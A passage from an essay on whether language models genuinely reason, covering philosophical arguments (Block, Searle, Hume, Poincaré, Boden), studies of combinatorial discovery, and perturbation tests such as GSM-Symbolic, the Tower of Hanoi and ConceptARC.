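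OpenAI's announcement quoted Shankar's conclusion without his qualifications. He had not met the problem before he saw the proof, which he describes as loosely a generalisation of Erdős's own construction and as very "human", though extremely ingenious. So he does not claim that the ideas were unprecedented, and he does not say whether the model understood them. Wood is less impressed by the difficulty. She believes that a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's solution. But they would have found it by reasoning, so her point counts more against the model's superiority than against its ability to reason. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried and failed to build a counterexample, suggests that models may have an edge because they can explore intimidating constructions for longer without getting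 overwhelmed.

### Block's lookup machine

Block's sentence count comes from a paper that argues against judging intelligence by performance. He defines intelligence as "the possession of thought or reason", so his argument is about reasoning, not consciousness.

Block imagines programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After the questioner's next remark, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and it continues in this way. Its replies are sensible whatever the questioner types, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers supplied all the intelligence in the replies. He compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's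 moves to the other, and who seems brilliant until somebody notices the method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Philosophers now call this machine Blockhead, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies it to the current debate. One published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner workings. Block anticipated the more obvious reply that nobody could build the machine, since it would need 10^1,500 strings. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a machine that is possible only in principle is enough to refute such a claim.

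The best reply grants Block's point and separates two questions. The first is whether Blockhead refutes the functional view. It would refute a definition that required only good answers, but the functional view requires a system to link steps into conclusions, and Blockhead's programmers did all the linking in advance. The view therefore includes a small claim about process, as Block thinks any adequate account must. The second question is whether actual language models are Blockheads. The earlier count matters here too, because language models have limited storage and Blockhead does not. Block says that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, even though people had built it.

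The part of his argument that survives is that good answers never fully establish how a system produced them. A network can even change how it produces them. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes one that first memorised answers in modular addition (clock arithmetic), then learned a general method and finally discarded what it had memorised.

### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that running a program is not enough for understanding, or for intentionality, the property by which a thought is about something. He imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and rules in English for matching symbols by their shapes. He knows no Chinese. People pass in questions about a story, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands nothing. Since he has done everything that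 a computer running the program would do, he concludes that the program would not give a computer understanding either. He extends the conclusion to thinking in general. The argument is about meaning. People often cite it in debates about consciousness, but it does not mention what the person in the room experiences.

According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be entirely inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Someone might say that a second subsystem in his head now understands it. Searle replies that this subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which, and that the systems reply assumes what it needs to show.

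The case for reasoning does not depend on resolving that decades-old debate. Suppose the questions in Chinese are about the triangle lemma, and the rules also let Searle write correct proofs for problems the programmers never considered. He would not know that the symbols were about points and links, but something in the room would still be combining steps into sound conclusions on unfamiliar problems, which is all the functional view requires. Searle says his adding machine understands "exactly nothing", yet he doesn't deny that it adds. Someone who believes reasoning requires understanding what the symbols mean can reject this argument, but they would be using a stricter definition, and no proof a model produced could show that the model met it.

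### Recent arguments for and against

Searle's question is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on whether models understand what they read and write. It also retells Stevan Harnad's version of the problem, which compares a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports an argument by Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun that a model's output cannot amount to understanding because it is not grounded in experience of the world.

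*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning*, by Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie, argues that a model which imitates thinking aloud, tests the result and tries again is doing one part of what people do when they reason. Kempt and Lavie would drop the "stochastic parrot" label because a reasoning model, unlike a parrot, uses its own output to make progress. They also worry that the label leads the public to underestimate the risks. Their main opponents, Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, hold that models lack causal theories of the world and so cannot make strict deductions. Kempt and Lavie accept that the lack of grounding makes models brittle, but think models' ability to correct themselves shows that they can do more than Felin and Holweg allow. The causal objection has little force in pure mathematics, where deductions do not depend on causes.

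Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues that "reason" is the wrong word for what these models do. He treats a model as a function κ that takes a text *x* and gives probabilities for what comes next, and he proposes two conditions for measuring how logical it is. If *t* rewrites *x* without changing its logic, the probabilities should hardly change, so the distance between κ(· | *x*) and κ(· | *t*(*x*)) should be at most some small ε. If a rule of logic leads from *x* to *y*, the model should almost always continue with *y*, so κ(*y* | *x*) should be at least 1 − δ for some small δ. In the triangle lemma, the first condition means that calling the points people and the links friendships should barely change the probabilities. Training does not directly enforce either condition. Højer concludes that any consistency a model shows comes from regularities in its data,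 and he would call the process inference in the statistical sense.

The measures are useful, but the second needs to be changed because a text usually has several valid consequences, and two of them cannot both have a probability above one half. Højer's conclusion is harder to accept because his description of a model as a process whose next state depends only on its present one also fits any ordinary computer with finite memory, including one that runs Lean's kernel. The description therefore cannot by itself show that a system does not follow logic. He is right that nothing guarantees a model's consistency, but the functional view requires only reliability, and people have no guarantee of consistency either.

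*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) explains the appearance of reasoning in a similar way. Human reasoning has left patterns in text, and when a model reproduces them, we can read its output as reasoning. For example, a model often follows "smoke" with "fire" because the words occur together. On this account, a model that sometimes beats people at reasoning tasks has often just overfitted to common patterns. That may be true of many test questions, but it doesn't explain well how a model could find a proof that most specialists did not expect to exist. The explanation works better if "pattern" includes patterns in how proofs work, but a system that had learned those would have learned a good deal of reasoning.

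Neither side can use more solved problems to settle whether models understand. *Asymmetric Communication* cites the philosopher O'Connor, who concludes that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model takes part in language as a fellow speaker. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) asks more narrowly whether the process behind a correct answer has the structure of understanding why the answer is correct. Epistemologists distinguish such understanding from merely having true beliefs, because it requires grasping how the explanation fits together. The paper connects its question to whether artificial systems deserve epistemic credit. A model could meet the functional definition of reasoning without having this kind of understanding.

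## The case that people also discover by recombining

Sceptics say that models only recombine human work, and their opponents usually reply that models do more than that. A third position is that even proof that a model had only recombined ideas would not show that it had failed to reason, because people also make discoveries by joining ideas they already have. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI came close to this position, and philosophers and mathematicians held versions of it long before there were computers.

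### Hume's golden mountain

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that the mind creates only by "compounding, transposing, augmenting, or diminishing" what the senses and experience provide. Someone who imagines a golden mountain joins the idea of gold to the idea of a mountain. Hume's first reason was that any idea, however grand, can be broken down into simple ideas copied from earlier perceptions or feelings. His second was that people who lack a sense also lack the ideas that go with it, so a person born blind has no notion of colour. He challenged anyone who disagreed to produce an idea without such a source.

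Hume then offered a counterexample himself. A man who has seen every shade of blue except one would notice a gap if the others were laid out from dark to light, and Hume thought he could probably imagine the missing shade. Hume considered the case too unusual to affect his general rule, but mathematicians fill gaps like this all the time. In the triangle lemma, more than *n*²/4 links among *n* points force three mutually linked points. More than *n*²/3 force four, and more than 2*n*²/5 force six. The multiples of *n*² are halves of 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, so a reader can guess that the missing value for five points is half of 3/4, or 3*n*²/8. That guess is correct, and it is hard to say which two ideas it combines.

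Hume's claim is too broad to settle much about models. If every human idea is a compound of simpler ones, calling something a recombination does not distinguish a great discovery from a daydream. Hume also thought the simple ideas came from the senses, which a model trained on text does not have. But he was explaining where ideas come from, not how people learn what follows from them. He thought people could discover mathematical truths "by the mere operation of thought", so he evidently saw no conflict between compounding ideas and reasoning about them.

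### Poincaré and Hadamard on choosing

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote in *L'Invention Mathématique* that anyone can make new combinations of known mathematical objects, but that infinitely many are possible and most are of no interest. He described invention as "discernment, choice." He thought the most fruitful combinations often join distant fields, although most combinations of that kind are useless too.

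Poincaré's evidence was his own work on what he called Fuchsian functions. He spent fifteen days trying to prove they could not exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide "until pairs interlocked". By morning he had shown that one class of them did exist. Later, as he stepped onto an omnibus, he realised that the transformations he had used to define the functions were identical to those of non-Euclidean geometry. He had not been thinking about mathematics, and he checked the idea only when he got home.

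Poincaré suspected that the unconscious mind makes many combinations and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty become conscious. Even the unconscious could hardly try every combination, so he suggested that the earlier period of conscious work limits which ideas it combines. He compared ideas to atoms hooked to a wall. Conscious effort unhooks some of them, and these are the ones that later collide.

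Jacques Hadamard, another French mathematician, developed this account in a 1945 book. He thought it obvious that discovery in any field "takes place by combining ideas", partly at random, and that a sense of beauty then governs which combinations are chosen. He asked other mathematicians and scientists how they thought, and Einstein's reply included the phrase "combinatory play seems to be the essential feature in productive thought", which a blog post uses as its title. The psychologist Graham Wallas doubted that a feeling for beauty alone could drive a mathematician's thinking. Hadamard answered that Wallas had confused the motive for doing the work with the mechanism that selects ideas.

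All of this evidence comes from introspection. Poincaré and Hadamard themselves said that most of the combining is unconscious, so they inferred the rejected combinations and never observed them. Their account still fits the dictum attributed to Minsky, though in it much of the testing happens as the combinations are generated. Poincaré wrote that useless combinations "do not even present themselves to the mind of the inventor".

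Poincaré did not think a machine could do this, because the rules for choosing are "felt rather than formulated" and he could not see how anyone would build a sieve that applied them. His objection was reasonable when machines could only follow rules that somebody had written down. But a language model learns its rules for choosing the next step of a proof from training, and they are about as hard to put into words as Poincaré's taste. His reason for excluding machines therefore no longer holds, although this does not show that models choose as he did.

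If Poincaré is right about people, a discovery consists of recombined pieces, and reasoning is part of how somebody selected them and checked that they fit, so a result can involve both recombination and reasoning. This removes an objection to the claim that models reason, but it isn't evidence that they do. Kambhampati could accept everything Poincaré says about mathematicians and still call what models do approximate retrieval.

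### Boden's three kinds of creativity

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) defines creativity as the ability to come up with new, surprising and valuable ideas. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A girl who compares sleep to knitting without having read *Macbeth* has an idea that is new to her but not new in history. Mathematicians can check whether a model's proof is new in history by searching the literature. The dispute about reasoning is largely about whether the proof was new to the model, which outsiders cannot check while companies keep their training data closed.

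Boden describes three ways of reaching a new idea. Her examples come mostly from art and natural science, but mathematics has examples of each.

**Combining ideas.** A person combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, often by noticing that they share a structure. Poincaré's insight on the omnibus fits this description. A Fuchsian function keeps its value under a family of transformations, much as the sine of an angle stays the same when one adds 360 degrees. Poincaré noticed that these transformations were also the rigid motions of a non-Euclidean plane. He already knew both subjects, and the new idea was the connection between them.

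**Exploring a set of rules.** A person works within an accepted style of thinking, which Boden calls a conceptual space, to find out what it contains. After Poincaré learned that there were more Fuchsian functions than the class he had first found, he set out to construct them all. He described this as a systematic attack and did nearly all of it consciously.

**Changing the rules.** A person alters or drops one of the rules that define the space, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who suggested that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring at a time when chemists assumed that such molecules were strings. Matrices are an example from mathematics. According to Aschieri's *What Is Creativity?*, mathematicians treated arrays of coefficients as static tables until the mid-nineteenth century, when Eisenstein, Cayley and Sylvester began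 to treat each table as a single object that could be multiplied by another. To do so they had to give up the rule that *ab* = *ba*, because the order of multiplication matters for matrices.

The triangle lemma shows what this change made possible. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product *AB* is found by multiplying each entry in row *i* of *A* by the corresponding entry in column *j* of *B* and adding the results. If *A* is the table of links between points, then *A*² counts the two-step routes between points, and *A*³ counts the three-step routes. The diagonal of *A*³ counts the three-step routes that return to their starting point. Such a route is a triangle, which is why the matrix version of the lemma is about a positive number on that diagonal. Nobody could have stated that version before matrix multiplication was defined, because a table had no cube.

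Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, adds that the vast majority of original work by professional artists and scientists explores what existing rules allow. Even Crick and Watson, who discovered the structure of DNA, spent most of their time exploring possibilities opened by their rarer changes to the rules. She also admits that no sharp line separates exploring rules from transforming them. Even a trivial change of rule allows something that was impossible before, so somebody has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

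### Combinations in papers and patents

Two large studies measure how far human research relies on combinations. Uzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, analysed 17.9 million research articles from all scientific fields. They looked at every pair of works in each article's reference list and recorded which two journals the works came from. They then shuffled the citations between articles by computer, keeping the number of citations to and from each article the same, to see how often each pair of journals would occur by chance. The comparison gives each pair a score:

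*z* = (actual count − average count after shuffling) / standard deviation after shuffling.

A positive score means the pair is conventional, and a negative score means it is unusual. In 1980, for example, the journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 when paired with *Experientia* and −17.67 when paired with *Life Sciences*.

Most articles were very conventional. In the 1990s, half of all articles had a median score above 99.5, and only 2.67% had a median below zero. About 41% contained a noticeable share of unusual pairs, which Uzzi and colleagues defined as a score below zero at the article's tenth percentile. They also counted "hits", the 5% of articles with the most citations after eight years. Among articles from 1990 to 2000 that were more conventional than most but had some unusual pairs, 9.11% were hits. The rate was 5.82% for articles that were only conventional, 5.33% for those that only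 had unusual pairs, and 2.05% for those that were neither conventional nor had unusual pairs.

These figures describe which combinations succeed, but they cannot show that discovery consists of combining. The method counts every article with a reference list as a combination, even one that introduces a new concept. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton used his new calculus to develop his laws of gravitation but presented them in accepted geometry. A modern *Principia* written that way might have entirely conventional references.

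Patents provide better evidence because the US Patent Office records new components. It classifies what is new in each invention using about 161,000 technology codes, and creates another when no existing code fits. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied US patents from 1790 to 2010 and found that 77% had at least two codes. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

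Until about 1870, the number of codes grew as fast as the number of patents. After that, new codes became much rarer while patents kept accumulating. Both before and after 1870, about 60% of new patents introduced a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used, and the other 40% reused an existing combination. Youn and colleagues conclude that invention now proceeds almost entirely by combining existing technologies. Their conclusion depends on examiners' judgements about when an invention needs a new code, and patents cover machines and materials much more than theorems.

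Like Poincaré, Youn and colleagues found far more possible combinations than useful ones. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs alone, and inventors have patented only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. Some of the rest, such as "espresso-making toothbrushes", would have little use.

### Solving problems and building theories

Someone can accept all this and still think the rare exceptions matter most. The security expert Bruce Schneier and a co-author argue this in *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026), written before the autumn's proofs. They divide AI's mathematical results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. They agree that noticing an unexpected connection between subjects is a form of creativity, but they had not yet seen a model "developing a substantial new conceptual framework" to solve a problem. They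 are confident that one eventually will, and guess that it will be sooner rather than later.

In Boden's terms, the sceptics think models can combine and explore ideas but have not yet transformed anything. Boden expected nearly the reverse. In 2009 she considered combining the hardest of the three for a computer, because no program had enough knowledge of the world to tell which combinations were interesting. One of the best combining programs at the time, JAPE, made punning riddles from a network of about 30,000 units. Language models have since acquired that knowledge of the world, and even the sceptics now concede that these models combine ideas well.

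The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, distinguishes puzzle-solving from idea-generating. Puzzle-solving means answering a set question, such as whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Idea-generating means finding new concepts, which is easy to do badly. For example, Goedecke invents the "Goedecke set" of all natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime, a concept nobody has any reason to care about. It can take decades to learn whether a concept is worth having. Hard puzzles used to help people judge this because solving one usually required new ideas, and the solution was evidence that those ideas were useful.

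Almost five thousand mathematicians, including 25 Fields Medalists, have signed a declaration that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Goedecke takes their worry to be that models now solve the problems without producing ideas that people can use. He is not sure this is true, and he thinks it very unlikely that anything intrinsic to language models prevents them from generating ideas.

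Mathematicians had already posed the problems behind all the 2026 results that De Toffoli and Duede list, from the unit distance conjecture to the Riemann hypothesis. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) includes choosing the problem among the indispensable human contributions, along with creating concepts and organising theories. But a company that wants to demonstrate its model will naturally choose a famous problem, and a problem becomes famous only after people have tried to solve it. The list is therefore little evidence of what models would do if left to choose. Most mathematicians also work on other people's questions, and nobody thinks Andrew Wiles reasoned any less because Fermat had posed the problem.

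If models really are worse at originality, at least two explanations do not assume an inherent limit. *Hypothesis*, a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, proposes that the problem is documentation. It argues that people also recombine existing ideas and filter them through instincts they develop over a career, but rarely write any of this down. Published papers leave out the false starts, and most mathematics papers do not mention why anyone did the work. Students learn these things from mentors, but models have no mentors. In a case the post discusses from particle physics, researchers supplied the interesting question when they noticed that a quantity many would have expected to be zero was not. They worked out some messy examples, and an OpenAI reasoning model then found and proved a simple general formula.

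Aschieri's explanation is that training that rewards solved problems gives no credit for thousands of steps spent on new definitions unless a solution follows. I found no published experiment that distinguishes between the two explanations, but the history of reasoning models favours his.

 Papers document the search for a proof no better than they document inspiration, yet models became good at that search once training rewarded it.

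It is hard to judge whether models produced new concepts in late 2026. One candidate is the new code in OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, though it will matter as a concept only if people find other uses for it. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which is about 60,000 pages long, may or may not contain a new theory. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge published no readable version and bet that most of the proof was unnecessary. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". He also quotes Terence Tao on the later stage when mathematicians give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof". If a new concept emerges at that stage, it may be unclear whether the model or the proof's readers created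 it.

### A test for new concepts

Aschieri calls reasoning analytic if all its concepts are present in the premises, the desired conclusion or established techniques. Synthetic intelligence is the ability to create concepts that are general and worthwhile in their own right. He expects to know by the end of 2027 whether models have it.

A strict version of this test, requiring a new concept to have ingredients that nobody had before, would exclude nearly everything. Mathematicians build definitions from earlier terms. Matrix multiplication, for example, would fail because it is a particular pattern of ordinary multiplication and addition. A reader of Aschieri's essay made a similar objection, pointing out that Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture relied on Richard Hamilton's earlier work on Ricci flow.

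It makes more sense to judge a concept by what it allows people to do. Suppose someone wants to count the eight-step routes between two of ten points. Without matrices, they could add up ten million terms, one for every choice of seven intermediate points. With matrices, they can square the table of links three times, which takes 3,000 multiplications and gives the answer for every pair of points at once. Both methods use the same ingredients, but the concept of a matrix makes the work thousands of times shorter. Matrices also help with problems unrelated to routes, whereas a rich combination might solve one problem and never help with another.

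Researchers could test a model's definition by giving it to mathematicians, or to other models, and measuring whether it helped them solve problems it was not designed for. The Goedecke set would be a suitable control. Such a test would be slow and would miss concepts whose uses appear only decades later. For example, Hermann Grassmann published many of the central ideas of linear algebra in 1844, and mathematicians ignored them for decades.

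Most human researchers would probably fail this test with most of their papers. If Boden is right that professionals mainly explore, failing the test cannot show that a person does not reason, and the same should apply to a model. People have clearly created concepts together. Linear algebra took about two centuries to develop, from Leibniz's arrays of coefficients to Giuseppe Peano's definition of a vector space in 1888, and it did not depend on any single genius. It might therefore be fairer to compare a whole field with the thousands of agents a company can run at once, but those agents have been working on research mathematics for only a short time.

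## Tests of whether models follow a procedure or match familiar examples

Researchers can change the details of a problem and check within a few hours whether a model still solves it. A model that has learned a procedure should keep working when names, numbers, wording or problem size change, while one that matches questions to familiar examples should do worse as the questions look less familiar.

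In perturbation testing, researchers alter a question and compare the model's scores before and after. They don't need access to the training data, and the risk of contamination is lower because an altered question is less likely to appear in that data word for word. When Kambhampati's group renamed the objects in Blocksworld, o1-preview solved just over half as many problems as before. Scores often fall like this without reaching zero, so researchers have to work out what caused the drop.

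### New numbers and irrelevant facts

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, built the tests in *GSM-Symbolic* from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 arithmetic questions for schoolchildren. They turned 100 of the questions into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, then generated 50 versions of each to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, mostly small ones that anyone can download, along with GPT-4o and the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview.

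Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the altered ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions were in the training data. The difference was negligible for GPT-4o. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, even though the team kept the new numbers close to the original range.

Each model's score also varied from one test set to another, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Chance could explain most of this variation, though Mirzadeh and colleagues would not expect it from a pupil who understood the mathematics. If a pupil has an 85% chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of scores on 100 questions is √(100 × 0.85 × 0.15), or about 3.6 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 16 points apart.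 The spread would be smaller if some questions were much easier than others, but it could still account for most of the variation.

Every model did worse as questions got longer, and chance does not explain the drop. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. An extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. Another takes 25% off bills over $10, which brings the total to $18. Each added clause lowered the models' scores, but it also added a step where they could make a mistake.

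Adding an irrelevant fact to the questions lowered the score of every model tested. Phi-3-mini's score fell by more than 65%, and o1-preview's also fell significantly. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that left out the irrelevant fact often did not help.

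We would expect this from matching, because a number introduced by "but" in a school arithmetic question often has to be subtracted. The arithmetic was no harder than before, so the extra clause must have caused the errors. But the test also measures judgement about what is relevant, and a pupil who has learned that every number in a word problem matters might make the same mistake. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are poor evidence about the models that proved theorems in 2026.

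### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a later Apple study, changed the size of problems instead of their wording. It used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, which starts with *n* discs stacked on the first of three pegs in order of size, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

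One rule solves the Tower of Hanoi at any size. Moving *n* discs means moving the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moving the largest disc to its destination, and then moving the other *n* − 1 on top of it. The number of moves is therefore *M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1. Since one disc takes one move, *M*(*n*) = 2^*n* − 1. Three discs take 7 moves and ten take 1,023, but the same rule solves both.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model. They collected 25 attempts from each model at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move. On the smallest puzzles, the models without reasoning did at least as well as the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and all the models failed on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to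 collapse at seven or eight discs. Near the point of collapse, they also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were well below the limit on output length.

Two other findings seemed to show that the models were not following the rule. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt, so that a model only had to carry it out, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but made its first mistake before the fiftieth move with twelve.

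The same model almost always solved the five-disc tower, which takes 31 moves, but failed a version of River Crossing that takes only 11. In that puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger examples of River Crossing are rare on the web, so few were in the models' training data. This explanation fits approximate retrieval well, but the researchers couldn't check it because they had no access to the training data.

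### Output limits and impossible puzzles

The same month, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the collapse on the design of the experiments. (Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing and would have made it first author if the preprint server's rules had allowed it.) Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing tests was clearly right. They included unsolvable puzzles, with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and the researchers had counted every attempt at these as a failure.

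In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs and noted that most models had already failed at three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), from a team at a robotics centre in Spain, also repeated the experiment with only solvable cases. The Decoder reports that it largely confirmed Apple's observations, including the sharp drop in performance beyond moderate complexity, but disputed Apple's interpretation.

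Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of tokens, but the limit of 64,000 cannot explain failures at eight discs. A move takes about ten tokens, so the limit leaves room for solutions of up to twelve discs. In a revised comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit. Lawsen also suggested that models stop before they reach it, and quoted one that had stopped "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early could explain incomplete lists of moves but not wrong moves, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs the first error typically came at about move 40 of 255.

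Lawsen's last objection was that the models could solve the puzzle, but the test required the answer in an unsuitable form. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the 32,767 moves for 15 discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote one with very high accuracy, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues replied that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about reasoning. They are right about such a famous puzzle, but their own test has a similar weakness. It shows that the models could not reliably carry out a long procedure, but even someone who understands a procedure can fail to do that.

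### Small errors add up

A system that has learned the rule perfectly, but makes random errors on 1% of steps and cannot correct them, has a 0.99^*m* chance of getting *m* moves right. That error rate would ruin almost any thousand-step proof, and it also ruins long puzzle solutions.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
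| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The system's success rate collapses between five and nine discs even though it follows the same procedure throughout. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles of increasing size and found abrupt falls in accuracy, often of more than 50%. They expected real reasoning to get worse gradually and pattern matching to fail suddenly, so they interpret the falls as evidence of pattern matching. But the formula behind this table, which appears in their paper, predicts a sudden fall for the Tower of Hanoi whether a model reasons or matches patterns. Their finding that improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others is better evidence for pattern matching.

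Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether accumulated noise could explain such collapses. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 about 200,000 prompts across eight repetitive tasks. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models.) For the Tower of Hanoi, they labelled ten discs in random order so that a memorised solution would not work, and they supplied an algorithm in which the model writes the move number in binary and uses the position of the last 1 to find which disc to move. Move 6 is 110 in binary, where the last 1 is second from the right, so the model moves the second-smallest disc.

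Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew. Raju and Netrapalli attribute this to small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text when it chooses the next word. Independent slips, like those in the table, did not fit their data well, so they assumed that the errors were correlated and built up until they crossed a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r* and a number *q* of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For *q* = 2 and a task of length *c*, it reduces to

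accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²)).

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. With suitable values of *r* and *q*, the general formula fitted almost all the results. The formula also helps answer one of Apple's replies. Shojaee and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1 still collapsed when they made it always choose its most probable next word, and concluded that random word choice was not the cause. But that setting would not remove errors in attention.

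The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths, and when they made it follow a single algorithm, the formula fitted. They explained most of the collapses without assuming that reasoning had failed, but the addition result suggests that Gemini had no single procedure for adding numbers.

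Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in how developers trained older, now outdated models. He said the problem does not affect models from GPT-5.5 onwards. GPT-5 Pro is older than GPT-5.5, so the results from Utsho and colleagues do not contradict him. But he gave no scores, and he said it would be interesting to revisit Apple's results, which suggests he was not relying on a published rerun. His claim is plausible, because a model would not need a new kind of ability to get past ten discs. In the calculation above, reducing slips from 1% of moves to 0.01% raises the chance of a perfect ten-disc solution from almost nothing to 90%.

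### Shortcuts in puzzles with coloured grids

A model can also solve a problem by a method that works there but would fail elsewhere. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute, looked for such shortcuts. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

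Beger and colleagues asked o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to state each puzzle's rule as well as produce the grid. They sorted the rules by hand into three groups: intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, and incorrect. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent colours and, if there was more than one, choose the one with the second-smallest code number. This rule fitted the examples and gave the right answer only because of how the researchers had numbered the colours.

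When the models received the grids as numbers and could run Python programs, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, Gemini 60.4% and Claude 55.0%. People, who saw pictures, solved 73%. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and from Gemini came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people. o3 matched people on correct answers but found the intended rule less often.

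The comparison with people has weaknesses. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those rules had been unintended or incorrect, which is unlikely, the figure for people would have been about 26%, almost the same as for o3. People also never saw the colour numbers that misled models, and the researchers acknowledge that people might have used similar shortcuts if they had. Their main point is that a high score on these puzzles does not show that a model reasons with the concepts the puzzles are meant to test.

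A low score can be misleading too. When o3 received pictures, it solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. It often recognised the rule but failed to produce the right grid. Beger and colleagues did not test newer models, so these rates may not apply to them.

### Newly written puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen its puzzles in training. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generated 1,600 new puzzles based on the same 16 concepts, then checked each one by hand. Each puzzle has three worked examples and ten test grids, so a solver that relies on an accidental shortcut is more likely to fail.

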